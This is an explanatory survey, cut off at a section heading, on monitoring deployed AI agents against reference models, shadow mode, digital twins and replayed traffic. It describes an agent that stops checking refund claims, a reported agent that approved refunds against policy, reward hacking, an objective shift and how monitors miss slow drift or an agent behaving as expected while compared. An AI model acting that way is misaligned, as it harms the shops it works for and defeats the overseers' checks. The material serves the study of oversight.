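# Monitoring deployed AI agents by comparing them with a reference simulation

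## What it means to monitor an agent against a reference

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a sequence of actions and receives their results. Companies use agents to write code, book travel and answer customers. One way to monitor an agent after its release is to run a reference alongside it that provides an expectation to compare it with. The reference can be a second model, an older version of the same model, or a simulation of the world in which the agent works. When the agent departs from the expectation, a person reviews what happened.

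### The agent and its policy

*TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, treats an agent's behavior as a policy, a function that maps the history of interactions to the next action. The history consists of the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the results of those actions, which researchers call observations. Most actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a structured data object naming a function and its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a next, given the history h.

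It has to be a probability because the same agent can respond differently to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as one reason why testing before release is not enough. This variation also makes it harder to compare two systems, since two runs of one unchanged model may differ.

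Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. When a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, asks for a photo of the damage, checks the photo and issues the refund. After months of doing this, it starts issuing refunds straight after the order lookup, without the photo. Nothing crashes, and the customers are pleased. This example is invented, but Digital Today relays a similar account by Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for cybersecurity software, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

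### The monitoring loop

For the refund agent, with made-up numbers, the loop runs as follows.

1. Record the situation. Just before the agent's next action, the monitor stores the history: the shop's instructions, the complaint, the order record.
2. Query the reference. Given the same history, the reference puts 95% on asking for a photo, 4% on looking up the order again and 1% on refunding at once.
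3. Compare. The agent refunds at once. Under a matching rule that considers only the name of the tool, this step is a mismatch.
4. Accumulate. The monitor combines many such comparisons into a divergence, a number for how far the agent's behavior lies from the reference's.
5. Flag. If the number crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and perhaps holds the payment.
6. Review. A person reads the case and decides what to do.

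The fourth step matters because a single mismatch is little evidence that the agent has changed. In the reference, an immediate refund had a 1% chance, so an unchanged agent would issue about five among 500 broken-mug claims. Two hundred immediate refunds would suggest that the agent had changed.

A worked-out way of keeping score comes from a neighboring problem. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, wanted to know whether a probabilistic model of some system still fits the real one. ("Alignment" in their title means this fit and has nothing to do with an AI's aims.) Their monitor predicts the system's next state, waits for the actual one, scores the prediction and updates an average. One of the scores they use is the Brier score, which sums squared errors over all possible outcomes:

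B(q, x) = Σ (q(x′) − 1[x′ = x])²

Here q(x′) is the predicted probability of outcome x′, and the bracket equals 1 for the outcome x that occurred and 0 for every other. With the numbers above, a photo request scores 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.0042. An immediate refund scores 0.95² + 0.04² + 0.99², or about 1.88, where the maximum is 2. An agent that followed the predicted probabilities exactly would average about 0.1 at this step, so a week of skipped photo requests would produce noticeably higher scores.

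Henzinger and colleagues also put an interval around the running average. The user chooses beforehand the probability that the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run. Because that probability covers the whole run, an operator can check the interval continually without weakening the guarantee. The researchers tested the method on Markov chains, simple probabilistic models in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their result therefore supports the scoring part of the loop but does not show how well anything predicts a language-model agent.

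Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) present an early and fairly complete version of the comparison of two policies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but does badly at what they wanted. In one of their traffic simulations, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a highway. Its reward is average speed, but the designers care about commute time. Small policies learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the cars on the ramp, which keeps traffic moving on the main road but leaves the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

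To detect such policies, Pan and colleagues supplied a trusted policy, which humans had verified to earn acceptable though not maximal reward. They let an unknown policy choose the actions in five runs. At every tenth step, they computed each policy's probability distribution over actions in the current state and measured the distance between the two distributions. The mean or range of these distances served as an anomaly score. They tested the comparison and the score in simulation, on finished policies that they wanted to sort into acceptable and problematic, with no live alarm and no reviewer.

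Their procedure is an open-loop comparison. The trusted policy, which serves as the reference, never takes control. At every step, it receives the other policy's actual history and predicts only the next action. In a closed-loop comparison, the reference acts on its own in a simulation, and the monitor compares whole runs or outcomes. For the shop, an open-loop monitor would check each reply to each complaint, while a closed-loop monitor would let the reference handle a simulated week of complaints and compare the total it paid out with the agent's. The closed-loop version can reveal consequences that build up over many steps. But if the simulated customers complain differently from the real ones, the totals will differ for a reason unrelated to the agent.

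The comparison also depends on what the first step records. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a comparison of detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over, describes traces that contain each tool's name and arguments but not its result. A monitor that works from such traces never receives text that an attacker plants in a result. One representation in the study only counts how often the agent calls each tool known from training, so a run that uses only new tools becomes a row of zeros. If the shop gave its agent a new tool for store credit, a monitor built this way would not count the calls to it.

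Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible actions, and recommends stronger real-time controls for them. By that reasoning, the shop should make the comparison before the money leaves, and accept the delay. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which are already expensive.

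The least developed part of this kind of monitoring is how to respond to an alarm. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST workshops in 2025 asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear what to do with an anomaly once a monitor had found it.

### What an alarm leaves open

Suppose the shop's alarm goes off. The reviewer sees a list of refunds, each issued directly after an order lookup, and a prediction for each that the agent would request a photo before issuing the refund. There are at least four possible explanations for the mismatch.

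The reviewer may see the same list in any of four cases. The shop may have dropped the photo requirement for cheap items and updated the agent's instructions, but not the reference's. A faulty tool may make a photo request fail before it reaches the log. The underlying model's supplier may have replaced it with a new version. Or the agent's aim may have changed, so that its behavior is now directed at closing complaints quickly instead of paying the valid ones. This last kind of change is called an objective shift.

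The choice of reference can rule out some of these explanations before any alarm occurs. If the reference also receives the new instructions, it will probably predict the new behavior, so there will be no mismatch. Similarly, if a tool returns a visible error message, an open-loop reference receives it too and may well skip the photo for the same reason. Any remaining mismatch could come from a difference between the agent and the reference that their shared inputs don't explain, from ordinary randomness, or from the reference's own mistakes.

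| Reference | What it holds fixed | What can cause a divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | The model and its instructions at the moment of copying | Later changes to the deployed agent; chance |
| Earlier version | The model and instructions of a past date | Every update since then, intended or not |
| Smaller predictor | The patterns in the logs that trained it | Changed behavior; unusual cases; prediction errors |
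| Trusted policy | Behavior that people have judged acceptable | Worse behavior, and also better behavior |
| Simulated environment | The way customers, tools and payments respond | Changed outcomes; errors in the simulation |

An identical copy is the strictest of these references, and comparing the deployed agent with it can reveal tampering. But it is in one respect the least informative, because it can't reveal a fault they share. If the model was always disposed to skip photos in the Christmas rush, the copy skips them too. With a trusted policy, the problem is that some differences aren't faults. People trust the policy because it is good enough, often because it is small, and a more capable agent will differ from it partly by doing the job better.

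References can also become outdated. NIST's draft *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes a similar problem with profiles of normal activity on computer networks. A profile that never changes eventually becomes inaccurate, but if it adjusts constantly, an attacker can start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly enough for the system to treat it as normal. The shop would have this second problem if it retrained a small predictor every Sunday on the past week's logs. An agent that skipped the photo in two more cases out of a hundred each week might never stray far from a prediction based on the previous week.

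The table sorts references by what they are, but engineers also run them in different ways. One is shadow mode, in which a second system processes live inputs without acting on them. Another is a digital twin, a simulated environment that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one.

### Rules, judges and dashboards

Most organizations that monitor agents would first try something other than a reference. The oldest alternative is a fixed rule on forbidden actions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out the state that the call would lead to, and blocks the call if a written policy forbids that state. The agent then gets an explanation and can try something else. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, discusses versions that estimate the chance of a violation before it happens. These also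 make predictions, but only about whether a written rule will be broken. A rule against refunds without a photo on file would stop the refund agent on the first day, with less effort than any reference would take, but only if somebody had thought to write it.

A judge model can recognize misconduct that no rule describes exactly. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described an OpenAI system in which a language model reviews agents' sessions after they end. The model checks the agents' tool calls and internal reasoning for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Whether a judge would catch the refund agent would depend largely on whether it had information about the photos. Without that information, a transcript of the agent politely refunding a customer for a broken mug would look like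 good service.

Dashboards show aggregate statistics such as refunds per day, minutes per complaint and customer satisfaction. In the shop's bad week, the last two would improve. The refund total might rise, but it would also rise if the supplier had shipped a crate of badly packed mugs. A reference that receives the same complaints and photos as the agent would predict the extra refunds caused by the badly packed mugs, but not those in the bad week. A dashboard can use last month as a baseline, but a reference provides a baseline for each situation the agent meets. Aggregate statistics also reveal little about purposes. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how people use its models, cannot definitively establish what a user intended with a request.

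Monitoring against a reference differs from other monitoring because it treats unexpected behavior as worth reviewing even when nobody has defined it as wrong. Computer security has long used this idea. The NIST *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* contrasts signature-based detection, which looks for patterns of known threats, with anomaly detection, which looks for departures from a profile of normal activity. A signature for a malicious file named "freepics.exe" misses the same file if it is renamed "freepics2.exe". If the malware makes an infected computer suddenly send masses of email, that activity departs from the computer's normal profile whatever the file is called.

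The same experience also shows the weaknesses of this approach. Harmless activity is often unexpected. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the system was learning its profile, it will probably set off an alert. Such systems often produce many false positives, especially where activity is varied, and analysts often find it hard to work out why an alert fired. This is a serious concern for a customer-service agent, which meets something new every day. Bad behavior can also count as expected if it was already present when somebody built the reference.

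Whether the claim holds in practice therefore depends on two questions. The first is what such a monitor detects at a tolerable false-alarm rate, meaning the share of unchanged, acceptable cases it flags. At a 2% rate, a shop with 500 claims a week would have ten needless reviews, and an agent with a million individually checked steps a week would generate 20,000. The second question is whether the monitor detects shifts in the agent's objective, especially when the agent is capable enough to behave as expected while someone is comparing it with the reference. Few researchers have tested the whole loop on a deployed agent, so most of the evidence on both questions comes from tests of its parts.

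## Shadow mode, digital twins and replayed traffic

Comparing an agent with a reference is informative only while both are responding to the same situation. If the shop's refund agent is answering one complaint and the reference another, a difference between their actions means nothing. Engineers have three established ways to keep two systems in the same situation: shadow mode, digital twins and replay, in which a model receives recorded inputs later. All three predate language-model agents, so most experience with them comes from web services, cars and industrial plants.

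### Shadow mode

*Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019) explains how shadow mode works in software. A company sends its production traffic to both the old and the new version of a model, gives customers the old version's answers, and stores the new version's answers for analysis. The guide's example is a bank whose new credit model receives one wrongly built input. The error is too small to set off an alarm, and when someone finds it three months later, thousands of customers have loans at the wrong interest rate. If the bank had run the model in shadow mode first, it would have logged the wrong scores without using them to set customers' rates.

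The silent system must not affect the outside world. For example, the guide warns against letting each version collect the same payment or send the same email. Copying all the traffic can also double the computing capacity needed at peak times.

Tesla used the same idea in cars. When the company announced its shadow mode, Teslarati reported that cars would log when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and compare this with what the driver did. Tesla later described the mode in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles about its testing in 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International published parts of the letter, in which Tesla wrote that features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" and that it compares them with both the existing Autopilot and how people drive. A later letter, which Electrek quoted, also used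 the term for cars sending back data about road situations that Tesla wanted for training.

By 2021, collecting data had become a large part of the system. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers running on the fleet. The newsletter Dynamically Typed explains that these are hand-written rules for finding scenes that might be useful as training data. Su Qingtao, writing for the Chinese trade site 42HOW, points out that many people think shadow mode means a comparison with the driver, although some triggers have nothing to do with the driver. One fires when the radar detects an object and the camera does not, and another when the box that the vision system draws around an object jitters too much. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla also ran a new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output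 with the older network, the radar and the driver.

Su is skeptical about using the driver as the standard. Drivers make mistakes, and two good drivers handle the same junction differently. If a driver coasts to save fuel and the software would not have, the system uploads the scene even though neither did anything wrong. Some real faults also go undetected. When the vision system briefly misses an object, later processing may compensate, so the software still makes the same driving decision as the person.

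In all these cases, the silent system is a candidate being tested against the old model or the human driver. Monitoring reverses the roles, so the acting agent is checked against a silent reference. The agent's mistakes therefore have real effects unless the monitor holds the action back, whereas a candidate's mistakes in shadow mode harm nobody. Monitoring is also an ongoing expense, because the monitor has to run for as long as the agent does, while engineers can switch off a shadow test once they release the new version.

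The evidence for shadow mode comes mostly from the original roles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places it after simulator tests and before a limited release. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades for embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot's, first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow mode. In each repetition, the sandbox revealed 24 cases of policy-related drift but no cases of unstable retrying. Shadow mode revealed another 17 cases of drift and eight of unstable retrying. Live timing and inputs evidently provoke behavior that a test environment doesn't.

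A monitor can itself go through a shadow phase. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes this for a monitor of a language-model agent in production. The monitor checked fixed signals rather than comparing the agent with a reference. On the first day, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. In normal operation, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms on this stream of work, but it can't show that the monitor would catch a fault.

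### Replayed traffic

For replay, the shop needs a complete log of what the agent received and did. It can then feed last Tuesday's complaints to the copy of the agent it saved at launch and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. OpenAI has replayed production conversations to test new models. Replay can wait until night, when computing is cheaper, and the shop can run the copy twenty times on one complaint to measure how much its answers vary by chance. But replay can only find a problem after Tuesday's refunds have gone out.

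Replay follows the original conversation because the model receives the recorded history at every step. This works until the model asks for something that isn't in the log. Suppose the agent issued a refund, but the old copy asks for a photo that the customer never sent. The shop can count the mismatch and return to the recorded history for the next step, or it can let a simulated customer reply. In the second case, the rest of the conversation is simulated, so the comparison depends on the quality of the simulation.

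### Digital twins and residuals

Michael Grieves introduced the concept of the digital twin in 2002, though NASA had used similar simulations since the 1960s, including to help bring the Apollo 13 crew home. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a digital twin as a precise digital representation of a real system, with a two-way connection that keeps their states synchronized. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) gives a less demanding definition, which requires a model of the system, a growing set of data from that system, and a way of updating the model with the data, which an ordinary simulation lacks.

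To detect faults, the twin predicts the next measurement and a program subtracts the prediction from what the sensor reports. The difference is the residual. In the notation of Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticTwin*, it is

r_t = x_t − x̂_t

where x_t is the measurement at time t and x̂_t the prediction. Residuals are rarely zero, even in a healthy system, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The program therefore scales the residual by its normal variation and raises an alarm if the result is too large:

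z_t = (r_t − μ) / σ, with an alarm when |z_t| > τ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residual during normal operation, and τ is the threshold.

Suppose an incubator should stay at 40 °C (the numbers here are made up). Its residuals normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the alarm sounds when a residual exceeds 3 standard deviations, or 0.6 °C, in either direction. A reading of 40.1 °C gives z = 0.5, so no alarm sounds. If someone opens the lid, the twin still predicts 40.0 °C because its equations describe a closed box, but the sensor reads 39.0 °C. This gives z = −5, and the alarm sounds. If the normal residuals follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of healthy readings also cross the threshold, which at one reading a minute causes roughly four false alarms a day.

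Feng, Gomes and Larsen (2023), in *Model-Based Monitoring and State Estimation for Digital Twins*, compared a real incubator, a Styrofoam box with a heater and a fan, with its digital twin. When they opened the lid for about a minute, the measured temperature moved away from the twin's estimate. After they closed it, the two gradually converged. They tested only one box with two lid openings, and they report no false-alarm rate.

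Their twin stays in step by means of a Kalman filter, a method for combining a model's prediction with a noisy measurement. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

The gain K depends on how reliable the sensor is assumed to be compared with the model. With K = 0, the twin runs freely, without sensor data. With K = 1, it starts each prediction from the latest measurement. The choice of K affects what can be detected from the residual. The table continues the invented example, with an open lid that lowers the temperature by 1 °C per reading and a slow leak that lowers it by 0.1 °C per reading. It leaves out noise and assumes that the twin always predicts a steady temperature.

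| Gain | Residual at the third reading with the lid open | Residual at the tenth reading with a slow leak |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | −3.0 °C | −1.0 °C |
| K = 0.3 | −2.2 °C | −0.3 °C |
| K = 1 | −1.0 °C | −0.1 °C |

Every version detects the open lid. Only the free-running twin detects the leak, because the others keep adjusting to the falling temperature. But a free-running twin also accumulates its own errors. If its equations were wrong by 0.1 °C per reading, a sound incubator would produce the same −1.0 °C discrepancy.

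Some digital twins can run with or without incoming measurements. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin of a research reactor at Purdue University that corrects itself with measurements while the connection works and relies on its own model during an outage. Its detector also adds up alarms over time, so operators can distinguish a brief deviation after a settings change from a persistent one.

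### A faulty system or an outdated twin

The method assumes that the twin is accurate, but a large residual shows only that the system and the twin disagree. The twin may be wrong because it still represents the machine as it was before parts wore down or technicians replaced them. Mertens and Denil point out that model validation makes the same comparison as fault detection, but assumes that the machine is right and tests the model against it.

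Mertens and Denil's own experiment illustrates this. They built a twin of a laboratory crane, about a tenth of the size of a harbor crane, that carries a small container from one side to the other. To imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane down, they tried tightening screws on the cart, but they could not reliably restore its original state. So they left the crane alone and raised the maximum speed in the simulation. The crane then fell short of the prediction, much as a worn crane would have, although the fault was in the twin.

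Each measure's threshold was the largest error it had shown in ten normal runs. The root-mean-square error of the cart's speed crossed its threshold once the simulated maximum speed was 5% too high, and that of its position did so at 10%. Another measure, the total normalized Euclidean distance, stayed around or below its threshold even for large errors. In an earlier simulation-only test, every measure had responded to a wrong rope length, so success in simulation did not predict which measures would work on the crane.

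A twin therefore needs regular validation, and sometimes repair. Mertens and Denil had a program estimate the crane's true maximum speed from the logged runs. The measured value was 0.282 meters per second, and the estimates averaged 0.294 or 0.279, depending on the program's starting guess. This worked well enough, but refitting stops the alarm whether the twin or the crane caused the mismatch. If the bearings had worn, the updated twin would correctly predict the behavior of a worn crane, and the residual would disappear while the wear remained. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the change is acceptable before updating the twin.

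That decision is hard even with a good deal of information. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to identify the cause of each deviation. It detected every attack at the main site, half of them within 1.7 hours. But it correctly identified only 42% of them as attacks at the moment of the alarm, and 73% six hours later.

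When the researchers moved the system unchanged to a new simulated site, it raised 0.55 false alarms a day and labeled every alarm an attack. Refitting only the twin, on normal data from the new site, reduced the false alarm rate to 0.036 a day. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the twin's equations and chose false readings to satisfy them. The system detected 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, and labeled 2% as attacks. These tests all ran in a simulator whose sites share the same physics, which makes refitting easier than it would be in a real oilfield.

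### Where residual detectors fail

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, studied the failures more systematically. They took the stored residuals of five detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds, and asked whether the normal baseline, the predictor or the alarm rule was to blame. The detectors are mostly learned models rather than full digital twins, but they raise alarms in the same way. With many sensors, one standard deviation is not enough, so the researchers used

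e_t = ½ (r_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r_t − μ)

where r_t is now a list of residuals and Σ records how they normally vary together. With a single sensor, this is just z_t² / 2. A deviation counts for more when it breaks a pattern that is usually steady.

The baseline caused the worst failure. On recordings from a water-treatment testbed, the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training data would exceed it. Four of the five detectors then flagged about 80% of the normal moments in the test data, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. Normal operation had changed since training, at least as those four detectors measured it.

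Constantly updating the baseline can make detection worse. The same recordings include a ten-hour attack, and a baseline fitted to the preceding twelve hours ends up including much of the attack as normal behaviour. For one detector, hourly updates lowered the AUROC from 81% to 77%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 50% is chance.) Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent brought it back to 80%. Across all 15 combinations of detector and testbed, the average AUROC was 75% without updates, 76% with updates everywhere, and 81% with updates only where the normal level had clearly shifted. The researchers identified those cases by looking back over the whole recording, which a live operator cannot do.

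A better predictor didn't guarantee better detection either. On another testbed, Shi and colleagues added a component that cut one detector's prediction error on normal data by 27%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the original detector caught 67% of attack moments. The improved one caught 50% when they refitted the baseline for it and 72% when they kept the old baseline.

On the same testbed, the researchers compared two alarm rules that scored the same residuals differently, with both thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The score that separated attacks better overall caught 72% of attack moments, but its false-alarm rate was 2.2%, over four times the intended rate. The weaker score stayed at 0.5% but caught only 38%. A high AUROC therefore does not show whether a threshold will keep false alarms at the intended rate. Even methods with a formal guarantee, such as conformal thresholds,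 depend on new normal data resembling the old.

### When the twinned object makes choices

A digital twin of an agent differs from a twin of its environment because an agent may have several reasonable next actions that are nothing like each other. A closed incubator, by contrast, has one expected next temperature, with some noise around it.

Industrial companies mostly propose twins of the environment. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want a twin of the plant, building or patient to check each action an agent proposes before the agent acts. An agent that recommends medication would first query a patient's twin for harmful interactions. The text is an industry group's manifesto and contains no test results. Such a twin predicts the consequences of an action. A twin of the shop could predict that an immediate refund would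 cost $12 and close the complaint, but it need not contain any information about whether the agent would normally issue one.

A twin of the agent has to predict which action the agent will choose. The monitor cannot subtract one action from another, such as a photo request from a refund, so it needs probabilities and a rule for deciding whether two actions match. Synchronization is easier than in a plant, because the monitor can copy a text history exactly, with no sensor noise. Prediction is harder, because one new sentence in the instructions can change what the agent does in every conversation, while the physics of an incubator stays the same whatever temperature its owner chooses. Feng and colleagues could estimate the heater's temperature without measuring it, because known equations connect it to the air temperature. A monitor cannot estimate an agent's aims from its actions in this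 way, because no such equations connect them.

### Open-loop and closed-loop comparison

The Kalman gain controls how much weight an incubator's simulation gives to measurements over its own predictions. Simulating an agent involves a starker version of this choice. An open-loop reference receives the agent's actual history at every step, as in shadow mode or in replay where every step starts from the log.

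A closed-loop reference acts in a simulation instead, so its own action a′_t and the simulated result o′_t become part of its own history h′_t:

h′_{t+1} = (h′_t, a′_t, o′_t)

Once the two systems choose different actions, their histories differ too. The agent's customer already has the money, while the reference's customer is looking for a camera. From then on, a reviewer learns very little from comparing the systems' actions step by step.

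This happens even if nothing has changed. Two independent runs of a system with the refund example's probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% choose the same action with probability 0.95² + 0.04² + 0.01², or about 90%. If every step were this predictable, 37% of pairs would still match after ten steps, and 13% after twenty. Some runs would converge again, for instance when one of them had just looked up the order twice. A closed-loop monitor therefore can't treat every departure as suspicious. It has to run the reference many times and check whether the agent's outcomes, such as the total it paid out, fall within the normal spread.

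Open-loop comparison avoids this drift, but it has the same weakness as the twin that always starts from the latest measurement. Suppose the agent tells a customer that no photo is necessary. The reference then receives that message in the history and may well predict a refund at the next step, since the agent has effectively promised one. The only mismatch is in the message, so a monitor that compares only tool names would miss it. An agent could also move far from its original behavior in steps that each look likely given the one before.

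A compromise is to start the reference from the agent's actual history, let it run for a few simulated steps, and then reset it. The crane's twin similarly runs without correction for one container move and then starts afresh. For the shop, this would mean simulating the next few messages of a complaint several times, which takes extra computing. The useful length of each simulated stretch depends on how quickly the reference diverges from an agent that hasn't changed.

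## How well a reference predicts an agent that has not changed

A reference will sometimes predict the wrong action even when the agent is working normally. The share of steps on which this happens is the normal mismatch rate, and every false-alarm figure depends on it. If the shop's reference is wrong about one step in four while the refund agent behaves well, the number of mismatches will barely change when the agent starts skipping a few photo requests a day.

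Few people have measured this rate for the purpose of monitoring. The best figures come from engineers who were trying to make agents faster.

### Guessing the next action to save time

An agent spends much of its time waiting, first for the model to pick a tool, which may take a page of reasoning, and then for the tool's result. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by using a second, faster model to guess the next step. The system starts work on the guess while the slower model is still deciding, so the result is ready early if the guess is right and is discarded if it is wrong.

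The time saved depends on how often the guess is right, so these researchers report that rate, which a monitor's designer also needs. Their tests are open-loop comparisons with an unaltered agent, so every wrong guess is a mismatch with no cause worth investigating.

These figures probably underestimate somewhat how well a reference would predict an agent's actions for monitoring. The studies mostly count exact matches, because a precomputed search for "blue mugs" is useless to an agent that searches for "mugs blue". A monitor could accept both. The studies also need each prediction before the agent acts, whereas a shop that checks its refunds overnight can use a slower and better predictor. However, the agents in these studies work on benchmarks, and real customers' requests are messier.

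Ye and colleagues used ordinary models as predictors without training them on the agent. The models correctly predicted up to 55% of the agent's next actions across chess, online shopping and web search. In web search, three guesses per step included the agent's actual action 46% of the time. Stronger predictors sometimes scored lower in web search because they phrased queries differently from the agent.

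### A small predictor trained on the agent's actions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, trained the predictor on the actions of the agent it had to predict. Their main agent was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the predictor had 0.6 billion. As the agent worked through a set of tasks, they recorded each situation and the action the agent chose, then trained the predictor to produce that action. They left the agent's reasoning out of the training data, which had only about 900 to 1,300 pairs of situations and actions per benchmark.

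They then tested the predictor on new tasks. A prediction counted as correct only if the tool's name and all its arguments matched the agent's after a program had put both actions in a standard format. On OpenAGI the actions have no arguments, so only the name had to match. The table shows how often each reference matched the agent. In the last two columns, the reference is the agent's own model, with its written reasoning turned off or on.

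| Benchmark | The agent's work | 0.6B, untrained | 0.6B, trained | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | Choosing tools for a plan | 13% | 75% | 77% | 97% |
| TaskBench | Planning everyday tool calls | 25% | 75% | 85% | 97% |
| τ²-bench | Telecom customer support | 8% | 64% | 43% | 65% |
| BFCL | Function calls in a conversation | 2% | 67% | 63% | 92% |

Training turned a nearly useless predictor into a fairly good one, but it still missed between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the steps. The BFCL figure is inflated because it includes the agent's decisions to stop and reply to the user, which the predictor nearly always got right. On tool calls alone, the agreement was 49%. The BFCL figure is also based on only 99 steps from ten tasks. When Xu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a different agent, Gemma-4-31B, the small predictor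 matched between 64% and 80% of the agent's actions.

A larger predictor helped unevenly. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters added about 3 points on OpenAGI and 13 on BFCL.

The researchers also trained predictors on the benchmarks' correct answers instead of the agent's actual choices. Agreement fell to 70% on TaskBench and about 50% on BFCL. The training situations also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a drop makes sense because an agent has habits, some of them mistakes, that a predictor trained only on correct answers will miss. This is awkward for the shop, because the reference with the fewest mismatches is one that has learned the agent's bad habits along with its good ones.

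### Unfamiliar work

A predictor trained on logs does best on work that resembles the logs. In OpenAGI, 40 of the 63 test tasks led the agent through a sequence of actions that also occurred in training. The predictor matched 82% of steps on those tasks and 65% on the other 23. The agent's agreement with itself was 98% on one group and 96% on the other, so the gap reflects the predictor's training, not more erratic behavior by the agent.

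Predictors were much less accurate on benchmarks they were not trained on. The one trained on OpenAGI matched 30% of the agent's actions on TaskBench, and the one trained on TaskBench matched 23% on OpenAGI, compared with about 75% for each on its own benchmark. An untrained model would have matched 25% on TaskBench and 13% on OpenAGI. For all other pairings of training and test benchmarks, accuracy was close to that of an untrained model.

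Part of that loss probably comes from new tools and a new answer format, so a shop that starts selling plates as well as mugs need not expect the reference's accuracy to collapse. But if the shop gives its refund agent a new job, such as chasing late deliveries, most of the reference's predictions could be wrong even if the agent does the job well.

Retraining quickly improves a predictor's agreement with the agent. When Xu and colleagues started with an untrained predictor and updated it as the agent worked, agreement on OpenAGI reached 53% after 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after 250. But like any constantly updated profile, the predictor also learns any faults that have appeared in the agent's behaviour.

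*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did not train its predictor, GPT-4.1-mini, but gave it notes on the agent's past runs and on its own past mistakes. With GPT-5-mini as the agent on web-browsing tasks, the predictor got 20% of actions right without the notes and 24% with them. On a version of the tasks that involves images, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 17%. On customer-service tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent, it rose from 13% to 20%, but there the predictor had to guess the environment's response before it could predict the agent's next action, which an open-loop monitor does not have to do. The paper's highest figure, 40%, is for predicting the responses of a simulated household, not the actions of an agent.

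These rates are far below those in *LEAP*. The agents were stronger, the tasks were different and the predictor had no training on their logs, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. None of these studies trained a small predictor on the logs of a frontier agent, so the normal mismatch rate is unknown for the agents that people would most want to monitor.

### Tool names and arguments

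A tool call's arguments are harder to predict than the tool's name. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-32B state its next tool call at the start of its reasoning, then compared this early answer with the call it eventually made. Across five benchmarks, the tool's name matched in 75% to almost 100% of cases, and the exact arguments matched in 8% to 84%.

The same pattern appears when one agent repeats a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. The similarity between two runs' sequences of tools averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the overlap between the arguments passed to those tools averaged 0.69. The final messages were word-for-word the same in under 5% of pairs of runs.

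Argument overlap was lower for vague requests. It was 0.52 when the task had several sensible solutions, such as preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 when the task was well defined. Overlap would presumably also be lower for the refund agent if a customer wrote only "not happy with the mug".

Much of the variation in arguments seems harmless. Yagubyan found no significant relationship between argument overlap and success at the task. The models succeeded in 90% of runs where the sequence of tools was steady and 61% where it was not. This favors comparing only the names of tools, which would remove many unimportant mismatches. But it would also miss harmful differences in arguments, such as a refund of $1,200 for a $12 mug.

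Yagubyan suggests checking only an agent's first two tool calls against a reference run, because 60% of first differences occurred in those calls. This advice is weaker than it sounds, because the first two calls were most of the run. Even the hard tasks averaged only about three. The differences also came from unchanged agents, so a monitor that caught them would be catching normal variation.

### Why a model disagrees with itself

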